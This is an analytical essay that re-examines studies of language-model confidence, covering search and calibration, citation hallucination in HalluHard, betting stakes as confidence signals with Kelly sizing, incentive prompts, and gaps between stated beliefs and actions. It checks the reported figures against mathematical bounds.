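| Model | Right, no search | Right, with search | ECE, no search | ECE, with search | Brier score, no search | Brier score, with search |
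|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Every model answered more questions correctly with search, and every calibration measure got worse. Kale concludes that search made all four models systematically overconfident.

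The table doesn't support that conclusion. GPT-5 got 9.3% of the questions wrong with search, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 0.093, but the reported value is 0.17. The other three models' ECEs also exceed their error rates, although Haiku 4.5's does so only barely (0.26 against 0.253).

The Brier scores fit even less well. Suppose a model gives confidence c to a group of answers and a share a of them are right. The identity that proves the Brier score is proper gives the group's average penalty:

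(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

If the model is overconfident, c is between a and 1. The penalty is then highest at c = 1, where it equals 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. An overconfident model's Brier score therefore can't exceed its share of wrong answers either. With search, all four models' scores exceed this limit, and three are at least double it.

The reported figures imply that GPT-5 is underconfident. Its wrong answers can add at most 0.093 to its Brier score of 0.29, so its right answers must add at least 0.197. A right answer at confidence p adds (1 − p)², which is never more than 1 − p, so confidence below 100% on right answers must lower the model's average confidence by at least 19.7 points. That average is therefore at most 80%, which is at least 10 points below the model's accuracy. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives an average confidence of at most 72%, compared with an accuracy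 of 86.8%.

### Counts that don't match the accuracies

Some of the reported accuracies must also be wrong, or come from different runs. For the questions on which a model searched, Kale counts how many answers were right or wrong with search and without it. Adding the questions on which the model didn't search, and assuming it got all of those right, gives the highest accuracy that the counts allow:

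| Model | Questions searched | Highest accuracy, no search | Reported, no search | Highest accuracy, with search | Reported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 607 | 53.6% | 52.3% | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 681 | 44.1% | 41.4% | 77.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 655 | 46.6% | 75.5% | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 602 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

Without search, GPT-5's reported accuracy is 29 points above the maximum, and Sonnet 4.6's is 21 points above it. Kale's margins of error are at most 5 points, so they can't explain these gaps. GPT-5-mini's accuracy exceeds its maximum only with search, and by less than its margin of error.

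Kale may have calculated the ECEs only for the questions on which a model searched, which could explain why they are high. GPT-5 got 20% of those questions wrong, which would allow an ECE of 0.17. But the Brier scores would still be too high for all four models, with GPT-5's at 0.29 against a limit of 0.20 and Sonnet's at 0.41 against a limit of about 0.23.

The accuracy figures for Haiku 4.5 do agree with each other. It searched on 681 questions, and search corrected 295 wrong answers, made 33 right answers wrong, and left 210 right and 143 wrong. Combined with its reported accuracy on the questions it answered without searching, these counts give an overall accuracy of 74.7%, which matches the published figure. The study therefore provides good evidence that search helped Haiku answer more questions correctly. It doesn't provide usable evidence that search made any of the four models overconfident,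 and the pilot on a small model remains the more direct evidence for that.

### A second search as a warning

A second search may also be a sign that Haiku's answer is wrong, and this sign doesn't depend on stated confidence. Haiku was right 77.7% of the time when it searched once, but only 35.1% of the time when it searched twice. The call totals imply that it searched twice on 57 questions. The other three models were also 14 to 32 points less accurate after two searches, though their figures are less reliable.

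Kale suggests that unnecessary searches can harm accuracy. A simpler explanation is that a model searches again when a question is hard or the first results don't help. A second search, which many search tools let the user see, would then be a useful warning even if it had no effect on the answer. But this warning would miss most of Haiku's wrong answers, because they came after a single search.

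Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. A model can't answer these reliably without searching. The four models got 61% to 71% right with their built-in search tools. As a simple alternative, Kale passed every question to Google and had the same model summarise the titles and short extracts of the top two results. With that summary, the models got 85% to 91% right.

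Failing to search explains only part of this difference. The models skipped the search on 6% to 13% of the questions, but the alternative gained 19 to 25 points, so most of the gain must come from better queries or better results. Kale attributed 58% of Haiku's errors on the dated questions to poor queries, 27.5% to poor sources and 15% to misread evidence. The breakdown for the other models is doubtful, because Kale reports sampling 150 errors from each but counts only 131 for GPT-5.

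Kale asked for confidence only on the older facts, so the results don't show whether the models were less confident when their searches failed. The questions about current facts would have been a good test of this, since the models couldn't answer them from memory.

### What a citation can tell the reader

A model that searches can also cite its sources. Readers can check a citation without relying on the model, which they can't do with the model's stated confidence. A citation can still mislead, because the source may not exist or may not support the claim.

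Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to measure both failures. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested must support its factual claims with citations in the text. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

One claim from their test had a citation that passed the first check but failed the second. The claim was that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and the citation was to the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the citation's details were correct, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper existed would have missed the error.

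The checking is automatic and has four steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims that have a citation.
2. It searches for evidence up to five times per claim, and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient.
3. It opens some of the pages it finds, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether the source supports the claim.

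A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. An older method, SAFE, relies only on short extracts from search results. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deeper in the document, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

Programming answers need a different test, because they seldom cite sources. There the checker looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and one such error makes the whole answer a hallucination. The programming rates below are therefore shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims:

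| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rates without search are high partly because the test makes the models cite documents from memory, which few people would ask them to do. The rates with search are more relevant to ordinary use, but even with search, about 30% or more of the claims in law, research and medicine failed.

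The rate was slightly higher with search in two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases could be due to chance. Each law figure is based on at most 1,500 claims, and each programming figure on 600 answers. With samples of that size, two figures can easily differ by 3 points in law or 5 points in programming even if the true rates are the same, and both increases were smaller than that.

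### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues report the two failures separately for the research questions. Since a claim fails overall if it fails either check, subtracting the missing sources from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. The last column divides that number by all claims with a real source:

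| Model | Source missing or wrong | Any failure | Unsupported, among claims with a real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 24% |

With search, more than nine in ten of the sources were real. Checking that a source exists would have caught the invented court cases that led to the $5,000 fine, but it helps much less here. Discarding every claim whose source did not exist would lower the failure rate from 53% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 30% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

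Part of the difference between the two models may come from what they cite. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited far more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model might find the right paper, read only its title or a short extract, and fill in the details itself. An encyclopedia page is easier to read, so a claim that cites one is more likely to match it. The lower rate for Opus 4.5 is useful to a reader who wants supported claims, but it doesn't show that Opus would do better with the same papers.

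A failed check also doesn't prove that a claim is false. Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of support, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The checker can make mistakes, especially since it reads only part of a long document. The hallucination rate also leaves out uncited claims, which readers can't easily check.

Two postgraduate students tested the checker by judging more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The checker agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of the sources and 87.9% of the claims' contents, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. If the 12% disagreement on content were all checker errors in the same direction, the share of unsupported research claims by Opus 4.5 with search could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%, instead of the reported 29.5%. Errors in both directions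 would partly cancel out, and the reduction from 83.9% without search is far too large to come from checker errors alone.

### Repeated citations and obscure subjects

Seeing the same source again later in a conversation isn't much reassurance. Depending on the model and subject, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. Failure rates also tended to rise from one answer to the next in the three subjects that require citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model builds on its earlier mistakes, since its input for each answer includes the whole conversation so far.

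Citing more sources doesn't reliably mean fewer errors either. On the legal questions without search, more reasoning led Opus 4.5 to cite 1,073 different sources instead of 734, but its failure rate only fell from 46.2% to 44.8%. GPT-5.2 cited 647 sources with reasoning off and 920 at its highest reasoning setting, and its failure rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. But between the low and medium settings, its failure rate rose from 28.8% to 33.5% even though it cited more sources.

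Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some were about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and more likely to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen nothing about an invented item but may have seen enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. A search could help most with questions about obscure items, but it may return only a title and a short extract.

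Reading the sources is the surest way to find claims they don't support, but it takes time. The two students needed about ten hours to check their 120 claims, roughly five minutes each. Running the automatic checker on the same ten answers cost $0.11 in searches, plus the cost of running a small language model. A company could run such a checker before showing an answer and mark the claims that fail. This would give readers a warning based on the documents, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

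## Bets in play money on other models' answers

Documents can't settle every question, so a developer may want a second model's opinion on whether the first is likely to be right. A yes or no doesn't show how confident the second model is. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether a bet would. Three language models predicted whether six others would answer mathematics questions correctly, and in half the runs they also bet a fictional currency on each prediction. Todasco registered the hypotheses in advance and calls the study a pilot. Its main claim is that the size of the bet is a useful sign of confidence, whether or not betting makes the predictions more accurate.

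### A hundred questions and a million coins

OpenAI's GPT-5 generated 100 questions whose answers a program could verify, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Six models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek answered them. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max made the predictions, and each completed three runs with stakes and three without. In each run, a model received the questions in four rounds of 25 and made one prediction for each answering model on each question, for a total of 600 predictions per run and 5,400 per condition.

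The predicting models saw each question and a short description of each answering model, including its approximate size, but not the answers. They therefore had to forecast whether a model of a certain kind would succeed, rather than judge an answer that a user had already received. After each of the first three rounds, they learned which answers had been right.

In the runs with stakes, each model started with 1,000,000 coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction. It won the amount staked if the prediction was right and lost that amount otherwise. The total staked in a round couldn't exceed the model's current bankroll, and the model's instructions were to make its bankroll as large as possible.

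### Accuracy with and without stakes

The models were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without. This is weak evidence that betting helps, because a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if stakes made no difference (p = .089). The difference in learning was clearer, with accuracy rising by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with stakes and by 2.9 points without (p = .011).

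A very simple rule beats both conditions. Four of the answering models were right on at least 90 questions and two were right on fewer than 40:

| Answering model | Questions right | Predicted right, no stakes | Predicted right, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek R2 | 95% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
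| Claude 3 Haiku | 38% | 47.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 47.6% | 29.1% |

Always predicting that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong would have produced 517 correct predictions out of 600, or 86.2%. The best of the 18 runs reached 83.5%.

The rule relies on knowing which models are strong, but the parameter counts in the descriptions were a good hint. The two weak models were listed at 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the others at 67 billion or more. After one round of results, the difference in strength would have been obvious.

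Most of what the models learned in the runs with stakes seems to have been this rule. One Mistral run followed it exactly, except that it predicted failure for Gemini on 25 questions, which is one round's worth. That run had the same accuracy in each of the last three rounds as another Mistral run and a Qwen run: 80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3%. These are almost certainly the rule's own scores. Its overall total then implies 87.3% for the first round:

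| Round | No stakes | With stakes | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |

In the first round, before any feedback, the models did 4.1 points worse with stakes, which accounts for nearly half of the extra improvement. The rounds also differed in difficulty, since the fixed rule gained 9 points between the second round and the fourth. Even so, the models with stakes learned something that the others largely missed. They went from 12 points below the rule to 2 points below it, while the models without stakes were still 7 points below it in the last round. The table of predictions shows that this is because the models without stakes kept predicting success for the weak models almost half of the time.

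Todasco suggests that a falling bankroll may give a model a stronger signal than a list of errors. But the two prompts differed in more than the stakes. One addressed the model as a careful forecaster and asked for as many correct predictions as possible, while the other addressed it as an expert gambler who hoped to earn a lot of coins. Any of these differences could also have affected how the model used the feedback.

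The significance tests also treat the nine runs in each condition as independent, although they all used the same 100 questions and the same six sets of answers, and several ended up with nearly the same predictions. A new set of questions could therefore change the result more than one would expect from the p-values.

### What a rational bettor would stake

For a stake to reveal confidence, a bettor must have a reason to stake more when it is surer. The pilot's payoffs give it almost none. If a prediction has probability p of being right, a stake of s coins at even odds earns on average

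p × s − (1 − p) × s = s(2p − 1)

The expected winnings are positive whenever p is above 0.5, and they grow in proportion to s. A bettor who wants to maximize them should therefore stake the limit on every prediction that is more likely right than wrong. The stake would be 100,000 coins at both 51% and 99% confidence, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

The limit on each round's total changes this slightly. A million coins cover only ten bets of 100,000, so in the first round the bettor would stake 100,000 on each of its ten surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. Its stakes would then distinguish those ten from the others, but still wouldn't rank the ten by confidence.

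Stakes become graded if the bettor cares about the logarithm of its wealth. This makes sense for someone who bets repeatedly with the same money, because each result multiplies what is left, and a bettor who always stakes everything will sooner or later lose everything. Suppose a contract costs m and pays 1 if the prediction is right. A bettor who spends a fraction f of its wealth on such contracts has its wealth multiplied by 1 − f + f/m if it wins and by 1 − f if it loses. The expected logarithm is

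p × log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Setting the slope with respect to f to zero gives the best fraction when p is above m:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

This is the Kelly fraction, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. At even odds, the price is 0.5 and the fraction is 2p − 1, so a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of its wealth at 60% confidence, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 95%. Anyone who knows the price and the bettor's wealth can therefore work out its confidence from its stake.

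*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) finds that a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m after a win and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a loss, where p is the bettor's forecast and m is the market price. The logarithm of this factor is the logarithmic score of the forecast minus that of the price. Since the logarithmic score is proper, a Kelly bettor gains nothing by betting as if it held a different belief.

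The pilot didn't reward Kelly betting. The prompt set the goal as the largest final balance, whereas Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of the balance. The pilot also capped each bet at 100,000 coins, or 10% of the starting bankroll, which is the Kelly stake for a single bet at 55% confidence. A Kelly bettor making one bet at a time would have hit the cap at any higher confidence. When 150 bets share one bankroll, the best stakes are smaller than the single-bet formula gives.

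The models nonetheless varied their stakes. Over the nine runs, their bankrolls would have covered about 840 bets at the limit, but they placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more. Todasco compares Qwen to a disciplined Kelly bettor, but in the first round of one run Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction, which a Kelly bettor would do only if it had almost no confidence in any of them. The models seem to have come to the task with a tendency to vary the stake with confidence, perhaps learned from what people have written about gambling. Another model, or the same model with a different prompt, may not do this.

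Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, found that models don't reliably size their bets well, even when the task rewards it. Five models each bet through a simulated season of English football five times, against real bookmakers' odds, and were scored on the growth of their log wealth. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning. But in 9 of the 25 runs the models used no principled method to set their stakes, and in 7 runs they wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it when betting. One model wrote the formula correctly but accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. All five lost money on average, mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'.

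### What the stakes reveal

Larger stakes in Todasco's pilot did go with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in coins | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 168 | 98.8% |

This pattern arises partly because stakes and accuracy both rose between the first round and the last. In the first round, the average stake couldn't exceed about 6,700 coins. The average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million coins before the last round, which let the models stake far more. The average stake in that round must have been at least 16,000 coins, because the models gained an average of 2.4 million from 150 bets. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period. Predictions with large stakes would therefore have been right more often than those with small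 stakes even if a model had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round.

Timing can't explain all of it, though. No run with stakes was right more than 89.3% of the time in any round. At that rate, about 18 of the 170 largest bets would have lost, but only 2 did.

Qwen's first run gives even clearer evidence. Qwen doubled its bankroll to 2.0 million coins in the first round, though only 76.7% of its predictions were right. Equal stakes would have earned it at most about 530,000 coins. To double its money, it must have placed at least 97% of its staked coins on correct predictions. It had received no feedback yet, so it had some ability from the start to pick out safe predictions.

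But that idea may have been only a view of which models are strong. A bettor that followed the fixed rule of placing large stakes on the four strong models and small stakes on the two weak ones would have been right on 94% of its large bets and 70% of its small ones, a wider gap than between most of the groups in the table. Even the 98.8% for the largest bets doesn't require much insight into individual questions. Gemini and the two DeepSeek models correctly answered 196 of the 198 numerical questions, or 99%, and made nearly all their errors on yes-or-no questions. A bettor that reserved its largest stakes for those three models' answers to numerical questions would have done as well.

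A warning about false answers has to distinguish between answers from the same model, because a user who already knows that Gemma is weak at arithmetic still needs to know which of its answers to trust. Todasco doesn't report stakes separately for each answering model, so the results don't establish whether the stakes help with this.

Across all the predictions, the stakes separated right from wrong only moderately well. The four groups in the table give an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, although the exact stakes might do somewhat better. The fixed rule, with its two sizes of stake, has an AUROC of 0.73. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different predictions, but the stakes don't appear to contain more information than the answering model's identity.

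Todasco also calls the stakes a calibrated signal, but the data can't show this, because calibration compares a probability with a frequency and a stake isn't a probability. Under the Kelly formula for a single bet, a stake of 40,000 coins out of a million implies 52% confidence, yet bets of at least that size were almost always right. Someone could use past results to match each range of stakes to a frequency, but the match would change as the bankroll grew.

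The models might have given a better signal if asked directly for their confidence. No version of the experiment asked for a percentage, so it only compares yes-or-no answers with a stake to yes-or-no answers alone. Almost any number that reflects confidence would look useful against that baseline. The results show that stakes carry some information, but not whether they carry more than the confidence a model would state without betting.

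### Promises and threats in other experiments

Todasco asked for a larger replication, and none seems to have appeared. Several other experiments have tested whether fictional rewards or punishments in a prompt improve a model's answers, and they mostly found no gain in accuracy.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 commercial models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The models were 68.6% accurate when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% accurate when told there was no payment. Each figure comes from 3,680 answers, so the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points. Some p-values in the paper's tables are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages alone rule out a large benefit.

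In an earlier test with much harder questions, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), five models were offered tips of up to a trillion dollars and threatened, for example with a punch. The study asked 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times with every prompt, and found no meaningful overall effect. Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because the study made thousands of such comparisons and, with only 25 trials per prompt, a 28-point difference is within the margin of error for a question that a model gets right half the time.

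These results fit the weak effect on accuracy in Todasco's pilot. A promise of payment can't supply a fact that a model never learned. It might change how readily the model answers, but neither study measured that.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, did measure this, and found an effect in one of three models. They gave the models short texts about people with the names of 995 celebrities. In one version, the text didn't mention the person's occupation, so the right response was "cannot determine". With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation anyway in 17.0% of cases. Adding one sentence that promised a bonus for every definite answer raised this to 29.3%. A threat to remove annotators with low accuracy, meant to encourage care, also raised it, to 25.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never made this mistake with any prompt.

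The threat may have backfired because the model treated answers as accurate if they were true of the celebrity. Nearly all of its unsupported answers were true of the famous person with that name. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, that wording can change the kind of errors a model makes. Praise for caution reduced confident errors in a small open model, while praise for competence led to riskier answers. Like the announced penalties that Zong and colleagues tested, these sentences can make a model more or less cautious. The direction depends on how the model interprets them, so a developer would have to check the effect on each model.

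### A fairer test of stakes

The most important addition would be a group of runs in which models give their confidence as a percentage. The same models would make the same predictions, with the same instructions and feedback, and answer yes or no either alone, with a percentage, or with a stake. If stakes are worth having, they should rank right answers above wrong ones better than percentages do.

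Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used part of this design. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure, and asked them to estimate their probability of success and decide whether to accept. The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted. Several earned more over the series, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell which tasks they could do improved only slightly. The models in Todasco's pilot may have learned in a similar way, by predicting failure more often for the two weak models. Measuring their prediction accuracy separately for each answering model would show whether they had also learned which questions that model could answer.

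Barkan and colleagues also found signs of risk aversion, since many models became much less willing to accept contracts while their stated chance of success fell only a little. A small stake can therefore reflect either low confidence in a prediction or risk aversion. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct. Stakes could likewise reflect a model's commitment to its prediction more than the chance that the prediction is right.

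A better payoff rule would give the bettor a reason to vary its stake. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, address this problem in contests where forecasters are paid for scoring better than the others. Under the usual rules, a forecaster who maximises expected winnings stakes either nothing or the maximum. Luo, Pennock and Wang add a charge that grows with the square of the stake, which makes the best stake proportional to the forecaster's expected advantage.

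In Todasco's game, such a charge could be s²/200,000 coins, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The expected winnings would then be

s(2p − 1) − s² / 200,000

and they are highest when s = 100,000 × (2p − 1). A bettor with 75% confidence should stake 50,000 coins, which earns 12,500 on average, while staking the full 100,000 would earn nothing. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, these payoffs are the same as the Brier score. A well-designed bet at even odds thus turns out to be another way of asking for a probability, and a simple percentage scored with the Brier score would provide the same incentive with less arithmetic.

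In three of the nine runs with stakes, the models bet slightly more than their bankrolls because they added up their bets incorrectly. A better formula also can't ensure that a model responds to it. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted when Zong and colleagues made a penalty a hundred times larger. Luo and colleagues avoid relying on the prompt by training a small network to set each model's stake from its internal state, using the payouts as feedback.

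A new experiment should also give the models the same budget in every round, so that large stakes aren't concentrated in later rounds, and vary the order of the questions between runs. It should use answering models of similar ability, or at least compare stakes only among answers from the same model, so that a bettor can't succeed just by knowing which models are strong. It should show the predicting model the actual answer, because otherwise it wouldn't test whether the model can tell if the answer on a worried user's screen is false.

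## Whether models bet in line with their stated beliefs

A stake can reveal a model's confidence only if the model bets on what it believes. Todasco's pilot couldn't check this because it didn't elicit probabilities from the models. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of seven models and compared it with how the models acted. The two often didn't match, and Pal and colleagues call the difference an action-belief gap.

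One study tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models bet on future events, decided whether to look up an answer, and responded to a user who told them they were wrong. Each test used two of three measures of confidence: stated confidence, token probabilities for "true" and "false", and agreement among 100 repeated answers.

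### One bet in numbers

Suppose a model believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. The model has $100 and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. The Kelly fraction is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so its best bet is $60 on Yes. In the table, the value of a bet is the certain sum that this bettor would consider equally good:

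| Bet | Money if Yes | Money if No | Value | Distance from best bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on Yes | $160 | $40 | $121 | $0 |
| $30 on Yes | $130 | $70 | $115 | $30 |
| Nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 | $60 |
| $60 on No | $40 | $160 | $53 | $120 |

A bettor with linear utility, who only wants the highest average balance, would put all $100 on Yes. Either way, which side to bet on depends on the price as well as the belief. If the contract cost 90 cents, a model with an 80% belief should bet on No, so a model that bets against its own confident prediction isn't always contradicting itself. Pal and colleagues therefore compared each bet with the best one for the model's belief and the price. They recorded how far apart the two bets were and whether both were on the same side.

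### From a coin toss to real forecasts

As a check, the models first bet on a fair coin when the market odds implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time, under both linear and logarithmic utility. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount, and Gemma chose the wrong side twice. Most of the models could therefore turn an obvious probability into a sensible bet.

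The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The "market price" was the forecast of a crowd of at least 100 people. Pal and colleagues first asked for the model's belief without showing this price. In a separate prompt, they then showed the price, warned that the market might be wrong, told the model to form its own estimate, and required it to bet.

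No model bet on the side its belief implied more than 79% of the time, under any combination of utility function and confidence measure the researchers used. Under many of these combinations, the GPT models bet on the opposite side most of the time, although GPT-4o had done perfectly on the coin toss. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero. Inferring these models' beliefs from their bets would therefore often get even the direction wrong.

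### What learning from the price can explain

A model could reasonably bet differently from its stated belief if it saw the market price in between. The price reflects a crowd's forecast, and a sensible forecaster may revise its estimate in light of that evidence.

Suppose the model moves a fraction w of the way from its belief b to the price m. Its new belief differs from the price by

(1 − w) × (b − m)

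When a model moves its belief toward the market price, the difference between them shrinks but keeps the same sign unless w is 1, and the Kelly bet shrinks by the same factor. In the example, a model that moves halfway to the price now believes 65% and should bet $30 on Yes. If it moves nine tenths of the way, it believes 53% and should still bet $6 on Yes. Learning from the price therefore explains bets that are smaller than the model's stated belief implies, but not bets on the opposite side.

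A model that fully adopted the price as its own estimate would have no reason to prefer either side. Since the prompt required a bet, it might pick a side arbitrarily, which could produce many mismatches. But the prompt also told the models to compare the price with their own estimate, and under logarithmic utility, a model that saw no difference between the two should bet as little as possible.

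Learning from the crowd's forecast can reverse a model's bet if the model's updated belief passes the market price. Suppose a model starts from even odds and its own evidence raises its belief to 60%, while entirely separate evidence leads the crowd to set the price at 70 cents. The model's belief implies a bet on No. Combining the two sets of evidence multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which is a probability of 78%, so the model should then bet on Yes. This can happen only when the original belief lies between 50% and the price. It also requires the crowd to lack the model's evidence, which is unlikely when more than 100 people with access to the news have made forecasts.

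### Other reasons for a reversed bet

The models may have misunderstood the task and bet on the outcome they considered more likely, regardless of its price. A model that put Yes at 60% when its price was 70% would then bet on Yes, although No is the better value. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The mistake would reverse bets in exactly the same cases as the separate-evidence explanation, so reversed bets in any other case would be evidence against both explanations.

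The prompt may also have favoured one side, because its only worked example was a bet on Yes. Suppose a model's belief is below the price on 70% of questions, but it bets on Yes 70% of the time whatever it believes. Its bets will match its beliefs in only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A preference for Yes could therefore explain why a model would bet against its beliefs most of the time, which random errors alone would not usually cause.

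The coin-toss prompt included an example of a bet on No, but it gave the wrong amount. For a belief of 15% and a price of 25%, it gave the Kelly bet as $13.30 on No, when the correct figure is $40. That error could affect the size of a model's bets, but it gives the model no reason to choose the wrong side.

Random variation can't explain much of the mismatch between bets and beliefs either. The sides each model chose with linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 90%, so its bets agreed with each other much better than with its beliefs. Caution can't explain the reversals, even though *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models tend to follow their own preferences instead of those a user specifies. A model that dislikes risk might stake less than the prompt implies, but it would have no reason to bet on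 the side it expects to lose.

### Searching when unsure, yielding when challenged

The other two tests involve no price. In one, Pal and colleagues gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool, which they described as reliably correct and to be used only when the model was unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is lower. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without searching. A score of 1 means this share always rose with confidence, and −1 means it always fell.

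Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's searches had almost no relation to its stated confidence, and Llama's had almost none to its token probabilities. The score measures only the order of the groups, so a model with a perfect score can still make poor decisions. If a model searched on 10% of the questions in its least confident group, 9% in the next and so on down to 1%, it would score 1 while answering 90% of the questions in its least confident group from memory.

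In the last test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer or changed it. A consistent model should more often keep the answers it is confident in. These scores are averages over four sets of questions, covering computer code, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The researchers collected repeated answers only for the open models:

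| Model | Consistency with token probabilities | Consistency with repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |

The GPT models, which often bet against their beliefs, were the most consistent when challenged. How closely a model's actions match its stated beliefs therefore depends on the action as well as the model.

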